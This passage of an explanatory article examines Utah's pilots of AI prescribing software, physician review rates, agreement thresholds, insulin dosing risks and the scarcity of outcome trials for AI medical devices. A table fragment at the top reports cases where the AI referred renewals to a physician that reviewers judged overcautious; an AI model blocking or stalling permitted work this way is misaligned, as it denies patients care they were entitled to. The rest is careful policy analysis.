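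| Passed the request to a physician | Considered this overcautious | 9 |

A second physician reviewed the renewals for which the first wanted more information. Only about 2 of the 72 recommended renewals failed to convince either of them.

A physician had to authorize every renewal, so these are not results from an AI acting alone. The pilot was still in this first phase after seven months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

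The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to patients' health records. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, lists stronger record requirements and an independent evaluation among the changes to the pilot.

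Agreement is also a limited test because some disagreement is unavoidable. According to the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The Utah Department of Commerce sets a stricter standard for a second pilot, run by the company Legion. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Even that could miss rare dangers. If the software made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000 requests, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

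Reports differ on how closely physicians will check Doctronic's decisions in its next phase. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says physicians will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. With a 10% sample, a single dangerous renewal would probably go unnoticed unless it harmed someone.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's medical licensing board asked in April for the pilot's suspension. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. This is a good point about patients who see a doctor regularly, but a patient who can't get an appointment loses that chance either way.

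Utah has since gone further by letting software issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Physicians approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued. For the next 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions each day. The software can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. The pilot started in September 2026 and had no reported outcomes by early October.

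### Walking more or taking more insulin

Reviewing recommendations daily, after patients have acted on them, would be reckless for most changes of insulin dose but is reasonable for an acne cream, because a patient who develops a rash can stop using the cream.

| | 1,000 more steps a day | A higher dose of long-acting insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Foot injury or a fall | Severe low glucose, which can cause seizures or death |
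| How soon | Usually days or weeks | Within hours or days |
| Reversible? | Yes, by walking less | Not once the patient has injected the dose |
| Before acting | Ask about feet, chest pain and current medicines | Clinician approval, or proof from trials that the system doses safely |
| After acting | Discuss at the next appointment | Check glucose within days |

The same advice can belong in either column, depending on the patient. For a patient who takes insulin, extra walking can cause low glucose, so the clinician may need to adjust the dose first. Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its list for safety reasons.

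Yet software already doses insulin without a clinician approving each dose. In closed-loop systems, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Sue Brown and colleagues, 2019) compared such a system with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 people. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the control group.

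Clinicians could not review each of those doses, and the trial makes it unnecessary for them to do so. The system also makes small changes, works within fixed limits and measures the effect of each dose soon afterwards. Software that advises a new dose once a month has none of that feedback.

Few medical AI products have been through a trial like this. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and 12 had posted results. Only three devices, or 0.2%, were evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

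The search relied on ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so it may have missed trials registered elsewhere or published under another product name. Some of these outcomes also don't suit devices with a narrow function, such as measuring an organ on a scan. They are the right test for software that recommends treatment, because the advice is meant to improve the patient's health.
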